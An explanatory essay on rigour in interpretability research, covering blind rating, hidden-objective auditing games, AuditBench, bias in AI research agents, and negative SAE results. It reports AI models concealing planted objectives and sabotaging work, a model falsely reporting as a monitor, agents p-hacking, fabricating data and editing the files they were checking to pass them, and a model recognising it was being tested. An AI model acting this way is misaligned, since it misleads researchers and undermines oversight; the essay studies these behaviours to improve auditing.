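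In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated generated images for 100 random SAE features, with the names of the image generation methods removed. Both groups rated the EnergyDPS method highest. Removing the names may not have fully hidden the methods, since a rater could recognize a method's visual style.

For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated explanations of 40 features without seeing each other's ratings or the scores from the system under test. They agreed on whether an explanation passed in 92.5 percent of cases. This figure alone is hard to interpret, because two raters who pass almost everything will agree often even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

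κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two colleagues label 50 sentences:

| | Second rater: sarcastic | Second rater: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: sarcastic | 10 | 5 |
| First rater: not sarcastic | 5 | 30 |

The two raters agree on 40 of the 50 sentences, or 80 percent. Each calls 30 percent of the sentences sarcastic, so by chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58 percent. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.52. If each rater instead called only five sentences sarcastic, and they never picked the same one, they would still agree on 80 percent, but kappa would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

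The two researchers in *From Input to Output* agreed with a kappa of 0.826. With only 40 features, a rough 95 percent interval starts at about 0.64, which is still well above chance.

### Working out a feature before seeing its examples

Dunefsky and colleagues also used blinding on themselves. They randomly chose nine features from a transcoder for GPT-2 small and tried to work out what each responded to without reading any text that activated it. They worried that a researcher who reads the examples first will look only for connections that support the obvious interpretation. If the method for tracing connections is faulty, that researcher may dismiss its wrong answers and so overestimate how well it works.

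They could refer to a passage only by its number in the dataset. They were allowed to measure activations, trace connections back to earlier features, and list the words in the model's vocabulary that would most directly activate a feature. In most of the cases, they also agreed not to check which first-layer features were active on a passage, because those features often reveal its words.

For feature 355, they started with token 37 of passage 5,701, where the feature was strongly active. The connections led back to features for a semicolon at that token, a year just before it, a surname before that, and an opening parenthesis a few tokens earlier. They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations. They then looked at the passage, which contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

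They counted five of the nine cases as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one failure, they predicted a feature for biology as a field of study, but the feature also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. In one of the partial successes, they expected past-tense synonyms of "to catch" but found only forms of "caught". The feature was also far more active on "He was caught" than on "He caught the ball", which they hadn't predicted.

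The researchers made their guesses blind but then judged for themselves how well each one matched the examples, so the grading was not blind. One guess they counted as a success was that a feature would be largely uninterpretable and sometimes respond to Cyrillic text. A stricter test would have been to shuffle the nine sets of examples and have a colleague match them to the nine written guesses. Random matching would get one right on average.

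### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, investigators search a model for something that other researchers planted in it. For one such game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek the approval of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blinded human teams discovered the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams used several techniques, including inspecting active SAE features.

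The game is a harder test than naming a feature from its examples, because the investigators had to find the objective themselves and the organizers knew the right answer. Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can sometimes find a concealed objective when their methods include interpretability tools. Measuring how much the tools contributed would require comparing similar teams with and without SAEs, and four teams are too few for that. Even the overall success rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 19 to 99 percent.

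People also can't play the same game twice, since they know the answer afterwards. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that attempted a challenge previously given to human teams. Researchers can restart an agent as often as they like, although the model's training data may include the answer if it includes descriptions of the game.

A game can also include innocent models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor received reports and transcripts from an automated agent that had tested five Anthropic models. Researchers had trained three to sabotage the company's work, and the other two were controls. The auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's summaries and average scores alone exposed only one saboteur. The controls also misbehaved, and one gave a false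 report while acting as a monitor, so an auditor who flagged every misbehaving model would have caught all three saboteurs but wrongly accused both controls. The test concerned behavior that the saboteurs had not been trained to hide, so it provides little evidence about finding a concealed goal from activations.

### Measuring what a tool adds

AuditBench makes the comparison that the four-team game could not. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. An AI investigator looked for the hidden behavior in each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses described the behavior, which is a generous standard.

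With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The benefit of tools that read or alter activations depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior and how they had trained the model not to confess. The table shows the average change from ordinary chat, in percentage points:

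| Behavior learned from | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Little change | −3.8 |

SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped with some models. One group was skeptical of AI regulation, and the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAE features. Two tools that used only the model's text raised this to 15 of 16. So the SAE features carried useful evidence, but the text-only tools were more reliable.

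### Are planted behaviors too easy to find?

A planted behavior provides a known answer, but it may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a habit in a model affects its detection. They trained 61 small models with three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so the models showed the habit about equally often. They tried several tools, including activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' answers revealed the habit 41.1 percent of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3 percent of the time in models that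 had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

No training method was consistently the easiest or hardest across habits and tools. A tool's score on one set of planted behaviors therefore poorly predicts its score on another, let alone on natural behaviors. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in larger ones.

Researchers also need to check that a planted behavior is actually present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) preregistered two conditions for its 13 AuditBench models, which were based on Qwen3-14B. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95 percent interval had to put its rate more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the behavior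 may not have been planted successfully. But the models that passed are also likely to be the easier cases, so testing a tool only on them could make it look better than it is.

### A blind test for a small lab

The sarcasm researcher can run a blind test with three colleagues, one to hold the key and two to rate.

1. **Mix in controls.** Take 40 sentences that strongly activate head 4 in layer 8, 40 that strongly activate another head in that layer, and 40 random ones of similar length. For a study of latents, include some from a network with random weights.
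2. **Shuffle the labels.** The keyholder gives each sentence a code number and removes activation values, highlighting and anything else that could reveal its source.
3. **Fix the scoring guide.** Ask whether each sentence is sincere praise, a complaint, sarcasm or none of these, with borderline examples of each. A neutral list doesn't reveal the favored hypothesis. Try the guide on ten spare sentences, revise it, and then leave it alone.
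4. **Use two raters.** They work separately, in different orders, and don't know about the sarcasm head.
5. **Save the ratings before opening the key.** If the raters later discuss their disagreements, keep the original answers too.
6. **Check the blinding.** Ask the raters to sort the sentences by source and to guess what the study is about. If they identify the source of 70 percent of the sentences, when guessing would give 33 percent, the paper should say so.
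7. **Report agreement and results.** Give the full table of the raters' answers, kappa, and the difference between head 4 and each control with an interval.

Raters may correctly guess a sentence's source because the difference under study is obvious. If head 4's sentences are more sarcastic than the others, a rater could notice the sarcastic ones and infer that they belong together. Accurate guesses therefore don't prove that the ratings are biased, but they mean that blinding can no longer rule out bias.

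Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. In 2020, people shown the images that most strongly activated neuron 4e:55 would probably have agreed that it responded to cats and cars. In the sarcasm study, a high kappa would show that the raters apply the categories consistently, but not that those categories describe what the head does.

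## Using AI agents to run or check the analysis

The sarcasm researcher could hand much of this work to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and decides what to try next. Once the dictionaries exist, an agent that needs eight seconds per analysis can run all 432 versions of the latent search in under an hour. It can write a fluent report on the best version and leave out the other 431. Agents can also check research by rerunning code that human reviewers rarely have time to open.

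### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often AI agents report a significant effect when none exists. They simulated trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants and 18 measured outcomes, none of which the program affected. They asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, sample and regression details. Four frontier agents reported a significant result in 54 to 98 percent of datasets, compared with about 5 percent for a test fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate. Some agents corrected for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

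Agents with less freedom may behave better. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers gave two agents a hypothesis and told them to choose the defensible analysis that best supported it. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7 to 26.0 percent for the first agent and from 23.4 to 24.7 percent for the second, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, the instruction made the first agent's verdicts more favorable to the hypothesis than its numbers justified. A researcher who reads only an agent's summary could therefore be misled even if the analysis is sound.

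### When a convincing report is weak evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, offer a general account of why AI produces false positives. The strength of a convincing result as evidence depends on a ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing result if the claim is true) / P(convincing result if the claim is false)

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. Good research usually has a high chance of detecting a real effect, so the ratio depends mostly on the chance of reporting an effect when there is none. AI raises that chance by making convincing results easy to produce. In the simulated trials, the agent GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in all of the datasets with a real effect and in 98 percent of those without one. The ratio is 1.00/0.98, or 1.02, so a significant result from this agent is almost no evidence of a real effect.

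One cause is selection. The best of many useless analyses can look convincing, as in the search through 144 heads, and an agent can run far more analyses than a person can. The other cause is leakage of the right answer into the analysis, as in circular analysis. Better figures and smoother prose can't fix either problem, because they add no information about the network.

Kamitani and Shirakawa propose measuring the bottom number by running the whole procedure, including the selection, on a case where the claim is false. The sarcasm researcher could shuffle the labels "sarcastic" and "sincere" in 20 copies of the data and give each copy to a fresh agent with the usual instructions. If 16 agents return a convincing sarcasm head, the bottom number is about 0.8 and the ratio can't be much above 1.25. The shuffled data have to look genuine to the agents. In early trials, Gunsilius and colleagues'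 agents noticed when the documentation gave the wrong sample size and spent time trying to explain the error.

*Phantom Evidence* is mostly theoretical, and its main worked example, on reconstructing images from brain activity, draws on the authors' earlier research. The paper acknowledges that nobody can count exactly how many analyses a researcher might have tried, but the control it proposes doesn't depend on that count.

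### Optimism in research agents

Interpretability agents have shown similar habits. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for the company's experiments, and calls them "biased toward optimism". The post gives three forms of this:

- **Shortcutting.** An agent that couldn't download a dataset made up data showing the trend it expected.
- **P-hacking.** An agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or built its write-up around the one input in 100 that gave a positive result.
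- **"Eureka"-ing.** An agent accepted 100 percent accuracy as a breakthrough when the cause was a bug.

This is one company's experience with 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, and it gives no counts. Goodfire expected many of these behaviors to fade as models improved. The simulated trials suggest that selective reporting had not disappeared by late 2026, although those trials used economic data.

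An agent's design can also favor good results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that carry out machine learning projects and write papers about them. Each system compares several versions of a project and keeps the most promising. The researchers reversed the versions' test scores but left their training and validation scores alone, so the version with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. One system, The AI Scientist v2, had never chosen that version before the change but chose it 49 percent of the time afterward. Both systems were choosing versions partly by their test results, so those results no longer gave a fair estimate of performance. Neither system trained on the test data, and the researchers found no deliberate selection of flattering measures.

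### An agent that already knew a published circuit

Researchers often test an agent by asking it to reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuit tasks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit and asked it what each one does. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching, read the results, and repeated this cycle about 4.5 times per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

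The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but the comparison had several faults, one being that some of the published answers were doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages, that token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

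Claude had also memorized at least one answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, it listed specific heads and their functions without running any experiments. For other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism. The memorization was easy to miss, because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, rarely used the original paper's terms and still made mistakes.

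To test whether the agent used its experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed with moderate shuffling but dropped sharply once shuffled values made up more than about 70 percent of the mixture. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success, though it may have helped. A simpler system that was given a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent, so better research also didn't raise scores in the comparison.

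### Swapping heads to test a grouping

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

1. Exchange the weights that determine where two heads attend, and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change.
2. Do the same with the weights that determine what the heads pass on.
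3. Average the two changes to get the distance between the heads.
4. For each head, compute *a*, its average distance to the others in its group, and *b*, its average distance to the nearest other group.
5. Average this score over all heads:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that many heads are closer to another group than to their own. The table gives averages for the five tasks tested:

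| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent's groups were better than random but worse than the experts' in every task, a result less favorable to the agent than the first comparison. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It checks which heads belong together, not what they do, so two heads that both respond to complaints would pass even if the agent labeled them "sarcasm heads". They also suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which is reasonable if the researcher then measures the chosen run again on new prompts.

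### Checking thirty studies by running their code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that evaluates interpretability research. They tested it on 30 research outputs: ten by agents repeating known work, ten by agents exploring open questions, and ten code repositories by human researchers. One of the open-question prompts was to identify a "precise circuit" for recognizing sarcasm, which assumes that such a circuit exists.

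The evaluator used a checklist of 23 items and ran three times on each output. If any run failed an item, the item failed.

| Area | Typical question | Outputs with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Do the plan, code, results and conclusions agree? | 80% |
| Reproducibility | Does the code run, and do the results come out again? | 93% |
| Generalizability | Does the finding hold for at least one new example or model? | 10% |

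A block of code could fail for repeating an earlier one or for an error that the agent fixed in the next block, so these figures don't mean that 93 percent of the findings were wrong. The rerun's numbers differed from the original's by more than 5 percent in 11 of the 30 outputs, but the conclusion changed in only one. The most common coherence failure was a lack of error bars or significance tests, which occurred in all 20 agent-written outputs and four of the ten human-written ones.

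Some failures were more serious. In one replication, an agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2 percent of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent had memorized the published conclusion. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan describes an agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's initial list.

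People using the same checklist as the evaluator found 87 problems. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each output, so nobody independent confirmed the extra problems. Some may be false alarms, since a single failed run was enough to count as a problem. The evaluator agreed with the judges more than 80 percent of the time, but if both passed three-quarters of items, they would agree on 62.5 percent by chance, and 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

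Running the code is particularly useful when an agent has replaced the planned method with one that gave a better result. Suppose the plan is to patch the sarcasm head with activations from the sincere sentences. The agent does this and gets an effect of 0.08. It then tries setting the head to zero instead and gets 0.80. It reports "a patching effect of 0.80", and a reader has no reason to doubt it. Bai and colleagues' procedure gives a fresh agent the plan and the code but not the report. If this agent follows the plan, it gets 0.08. Another agent compares the two numbers, and the discrepancy can be traced to the line that sets the head to zero.

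A study of acronyms contained a milder real case. The original agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and didn't mention the restriction, while the rerun used the full set and got 0.72. The unreported choice made the result look worse, so it was probably carelessness. Checking the code can also clear a researcher of suspicion. Human judges criticized one agent for switching to a larger model without justification, but the code showed that it switched only because the first model failed to load.

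The evaluator was also biased toward favorable results. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that it could justify a pass, despite instructions not to edit them. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change.

### Rules for working with an agent

1. **Log every run automatically.** Save the code, settings, output and time somewhere the agent can't edit. Save the instructions too, since people can push an agent toward a result. The team behind *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) checks finished sessions for requests to search for significance or exclude data afterwards. One user had asked for valid reasons to remove a particular date.
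2. **Ask a neutral question.** "Test whether any head responds to sarcasm, and report if none does" is better than "find the sarcasm head".
3. **Separate exploring from testing.** The first agent searches and then submits one hypothesis with finished code. A second agent, preferably based on a different model, runs the test from a preregistered plan without seeing the first agent's report.
4. **Withhold the confirming data.** Keep the final sentences on a machine or account that the exploring agent can't reach, because telling it not to open a file is not enough. Let the tester use them once.
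5. **Report the size of the search.** State how many analyses the agent ran, correct for them where the claim depends on a significance test, and give the results on shuffled data.
6. **Read some of the raw work.** Check a random sample of runs against the log, as well as the run behind the main claim.

### Can a recorded search reduce bias?

AI agents can keep a complete log of their analyses, including the abandoned ones that people forget. Researchers can also restart an agent with no memory of the result, which is impossible with a person who has already seen the data. Luo and colleagues found that an AI auditor that saw only the finished papers identified faulty projects with 51 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74 percent with the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects.

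Gunsilius and colleagues use restarts to correct the p-value itself. They run the agent's chosen analysis on many small random samples of the data and separate the samples where it looks at least as good as it did originally from the rest. Then they restart the agent on samples of both kinds and count how often it chooses the same analysis:

corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here *a* is the share of restarts on favorable samples in which the agent makes the same choice, and *b* is the share on the other samples. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna's shares were 10.1 and 0.31 percent. With those values, the correction raises a reported p of .01 to about .25. It reduced false positives from 98 to 5.1 percent.

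It also has drawbacks. Each analysis took 640 restarts, and with 240 the method detected a modest real effect only 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent for a test chosen in advance. The correction also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data. If someone tries ten prompts and keeps only the log from the best one, the log doesn't record that selection, so the correction doesn't account for it.

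Another possibility is to run many agents and report the full range of their answers, which shows at low cost how much analysts' choices affect the results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that independent agents reached widely varying conclusions from the same data, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that 150 agents disagreed about as much as human teams do. But agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it looks, because copies of one model share blind spots. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, 100 agents provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones, by the same formula as for clustered prompts.

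Logs can also be hard to interpret. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their fixed list of categories, and that one of these choices changed a conclusion. An agent's own account of its restraint cannot replace checking what it did. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' applications, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

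Agents don't reduce bias by themselves, and an agent asked for a compelling finding will probably add to it. Researchers can measure the bias by restarting an agent, which they can't do with a person, but this helps only if the lab keeps the failed runs and someone examines them.

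## Publishing failures and null results

A lab that keeps its failed runs still has to decide whether to publish them. Suppose the sarcasm researcher also looked for heads that detect flattery, boasting and irony, found none, and wrote a paper about sarcasm alone. Every statement in the paper could be true, but readers would overestimate how often such searches succeed. Publication bias is the same problem across a field, where positive results get published more often than null or negative ones.

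### The results that readers don't see

Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. Their tests have a false positive rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power, meaning that they detect a true effect 80 percent of the time.

| | Positive result | Null result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 true ideas | 8 | 2 |
| 90 false ideas | 4.5 | 85.5 |

If only the positive results are published, readers see 12.5 of the 100 results, and 36 percent of those are false. They don't see the other 87.5, so other labs may keep testing the same false ideas. If ten labs separately test one false idea, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a positive result, and that may be the only result published.

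The 36 percent depends heavily on how many ideas are true. If 50 of the 100 were true, only 6 percent of the published findings would be false. Flexible analysis raises the share. With ten true ideas and the 61 percent false positive rate that Simmons and colleagues got from four ordinary choices, about 85 percent of the published findings would be false, even if all ten true ideas passed.

These figures aren't estimates for interpretability, where many claims involve no significance test. But publication bias can occur without one if researchers write up their successes more often than their failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) knew of only two earlier papers in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, although SAEs had been a popular topic for over a year. Researchers may have left other failures unpublished, or few may have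 tested whether SAEs help with such tasks.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from their own research on SAEs. They had invested heavily in the method and wanted to know whether it was useful. They tried to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chat model, including requests with jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusal to help. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous instruction into capital letters.

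The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation, with probes that use only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few inputs is less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. But the ordinary probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. It scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

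The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This failure is unusually informative because the ordinary probe's success shows that the activations contained the information a classifier needed.

The SAEs did help the team find a fault in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison. The cleaner data probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

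The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that this experiment alone would not have justified the decision, and point to other failures in probing and steering models and in removing knowledge from them. The team kept SAEs as a tool and did not call them useless.

### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They created four difficult conditions where they thought SAEs might have an advantage: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

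For most of the comparisons, they used a procedure that prevents a researcher from picking the winner by its test score:

1. Train five standard kinds of classifier.
2. Choose the best one on validation data, and record its score on the test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the options and repeat the choice.
4. Compare the two test scores.

On average, adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement. Under ordinary conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With wrong labels or shifted data, the validation data were no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better. As an example of how an SAE probe can fail on shifted data, one latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 after the researchers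 translated the prompts into French.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the lead researchers had really wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results." SAEs at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had picked the best method using the test scores. The advantage disappeared when they used validation scores instead.

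Letting the SAE probes use every token in a prompt, instead of only the last one, also appeared to help. The share of datasets on which they outperformed the competing probes rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the competing probes still used only the last token, and when the researchers added a baseline that could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7 percent. Without that baseline, they could have published an encouraging paper in which every number was correct.

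### Did the tests suit the method?

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), accepts the negative results but argues that they all concern known concepts. A researcher who knows what to detect can train a classifier, and one who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can ask it to. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts and found that simple ones such as prompting beat SAEs at both detection and steering. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows which concept matters, for example when a researcher asks what makes people click on headlines. The SAE then supplies candidates to test.

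Sam Marks, one of the creators of the hidden-objective game, made a different objection in an online exchange. Even an SAE that divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not make probes work better on unfamiliar data, so the experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Marks also thought researchers had often chosen tasks where interpretability was unlikely to help.

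Neel Nanda replied that the DeepMind team changed its mind because of several failed applications and known defects of SAEs. Nanda would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than the ordinary probe, but took the large gap to mean that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* pointed out that every task used the same layer, which the researchers chose because the baselines did best there on average. Some concepts might be easier for an SAE to find in another layer. The commenter was told that this was a fair point but unlikely to make much difference.

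The defenders are right that poor results on known concepts are weak evidence about discovery, but claims about discovery also need strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find mislabeled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, then found that ordinary logistic regression could identify them too. Marks also acknowledges that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good baseline in the hidden-objective game.

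### Later evidence on SAEs

Some defects of SAEs can be fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces part of their instability to a single direction that accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models it studied. Dictionaries trained with different seeds reconstruct this direction from different latents, which then rank among the most important. In the affected models, removing the direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another dictionary from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent.

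This probably doesn't explain the failed probes, because both probing studies relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B, one of the few models without this problem. A more direct attempt, *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), changed SAE training and substantially improved SAE probes on eight datasets that differed from the training data, though probes on the original activations still did better.

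In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features. But these SAEs were still partly trained. In one version, each direction could move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves considerable room to learn.

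*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that ordinary probes can fail when the test data combine familiar concepts in new ways, and argues for better sparse methods instead of a return to probes. The 2025 verdict still looks right for detecting known concepts with the SAEs available then, but it doesn't show what improved SAEs can do.

### Choosing an objective task

In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew a broader lesson from the SAE work. The team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations in an interpretable way, and more once it asked what SAEs could do. Researchers can easily fool themselves, so Nanda wants them to test their ideas on objective tasks that stand in for their eventual goals. He thinks they can still explore freely, but that after about two weeks they should look for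 a task that could show whether they have found something true and useful.

Nanda gives the example of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference seemed to stop the model from recognizing the tests, so the researchers could look for misaligned behavior again.

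A score on an objective task leaves less room for generous interpretation than a set of examples does. But researchers still choose the task, and a lab could try ten tasks and report only the two that worked. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to the Google DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, supports the approach but warns that a task can drift away from the original goal as researchers optimize for it.

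### Why the number of attempts matters

Researchers can show their best examples honestly if they also report how many they tried. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the output. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, features for "rabbit" were active before it started the line that ended with that word.

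"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The paper describes its examples as success cases and a biased sample. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plan.

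Without the first figure, a reader might assume that attribution graphs can explain most prompts. The figure matters even more for safety checks. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden plan, and the method would reveal such a plan a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a check finds nothing, the chance of a hidden plan falls only to 7.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

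"About a quarter" is a rough figure, and the researchers judged for themselves which insights were satisfying. A fuller report would include how they chose the prompts, a definition of success set beforehand, and a list of the failures. The researcher studying sarcasm could write: "We searched GPT-2 small for heads that detect each of four tones. Only the sarcasm search found a head that passed our test. We chose the four sentences in the figure from 20 that we read."

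### Where researchers can publish failures

Many failed experiments are too small for their own paper. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post negative results, replications, criticisms and unfinished work, and others could comment or continue the work at any time. They call this continuous reviewing and intend it to supplement peer review. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and would warn everyone following a claim if a later experiment refuted one of its assumptions.

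Researchers currently gain little from checking other people's work, so the platform would give them public credit for reviews, replications and small corrections. Some people worry that the resulting standards would restrict creative research, and Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. A harder problem is that the platform needs active users and, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, has none yet.

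Some smaller efforts already exist. Second Look Research aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies, and ARBOR lets researchers share partial results on reasoning models. Machine learning conferences have hosted workshops for negative results, including "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and "Insights from Negative Results in NLP". An early progress update from Google DeepMind included replications and negative results that did not meet the team's standard for a paper. Anthropic also reports minor findings in *Circuits Updates* (2026), and asks readers to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

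These outlets make failures easier to publish, but researchers still choose which ones to submit. Registered reports remove that choice only for confirmatory studies. AI agents that rerun published code can't check unreleased studies.

### What remains unknown

Nobody can measure the size of publication bias in interpretability without a registry of the studies researchers began, including those they abandoned. A high share of positive papers could reflect publication bias or researchers' skill at choosing ideas. A fellowship program could start a registry by listing every project its fellows begin and checking two years later which ones they published.

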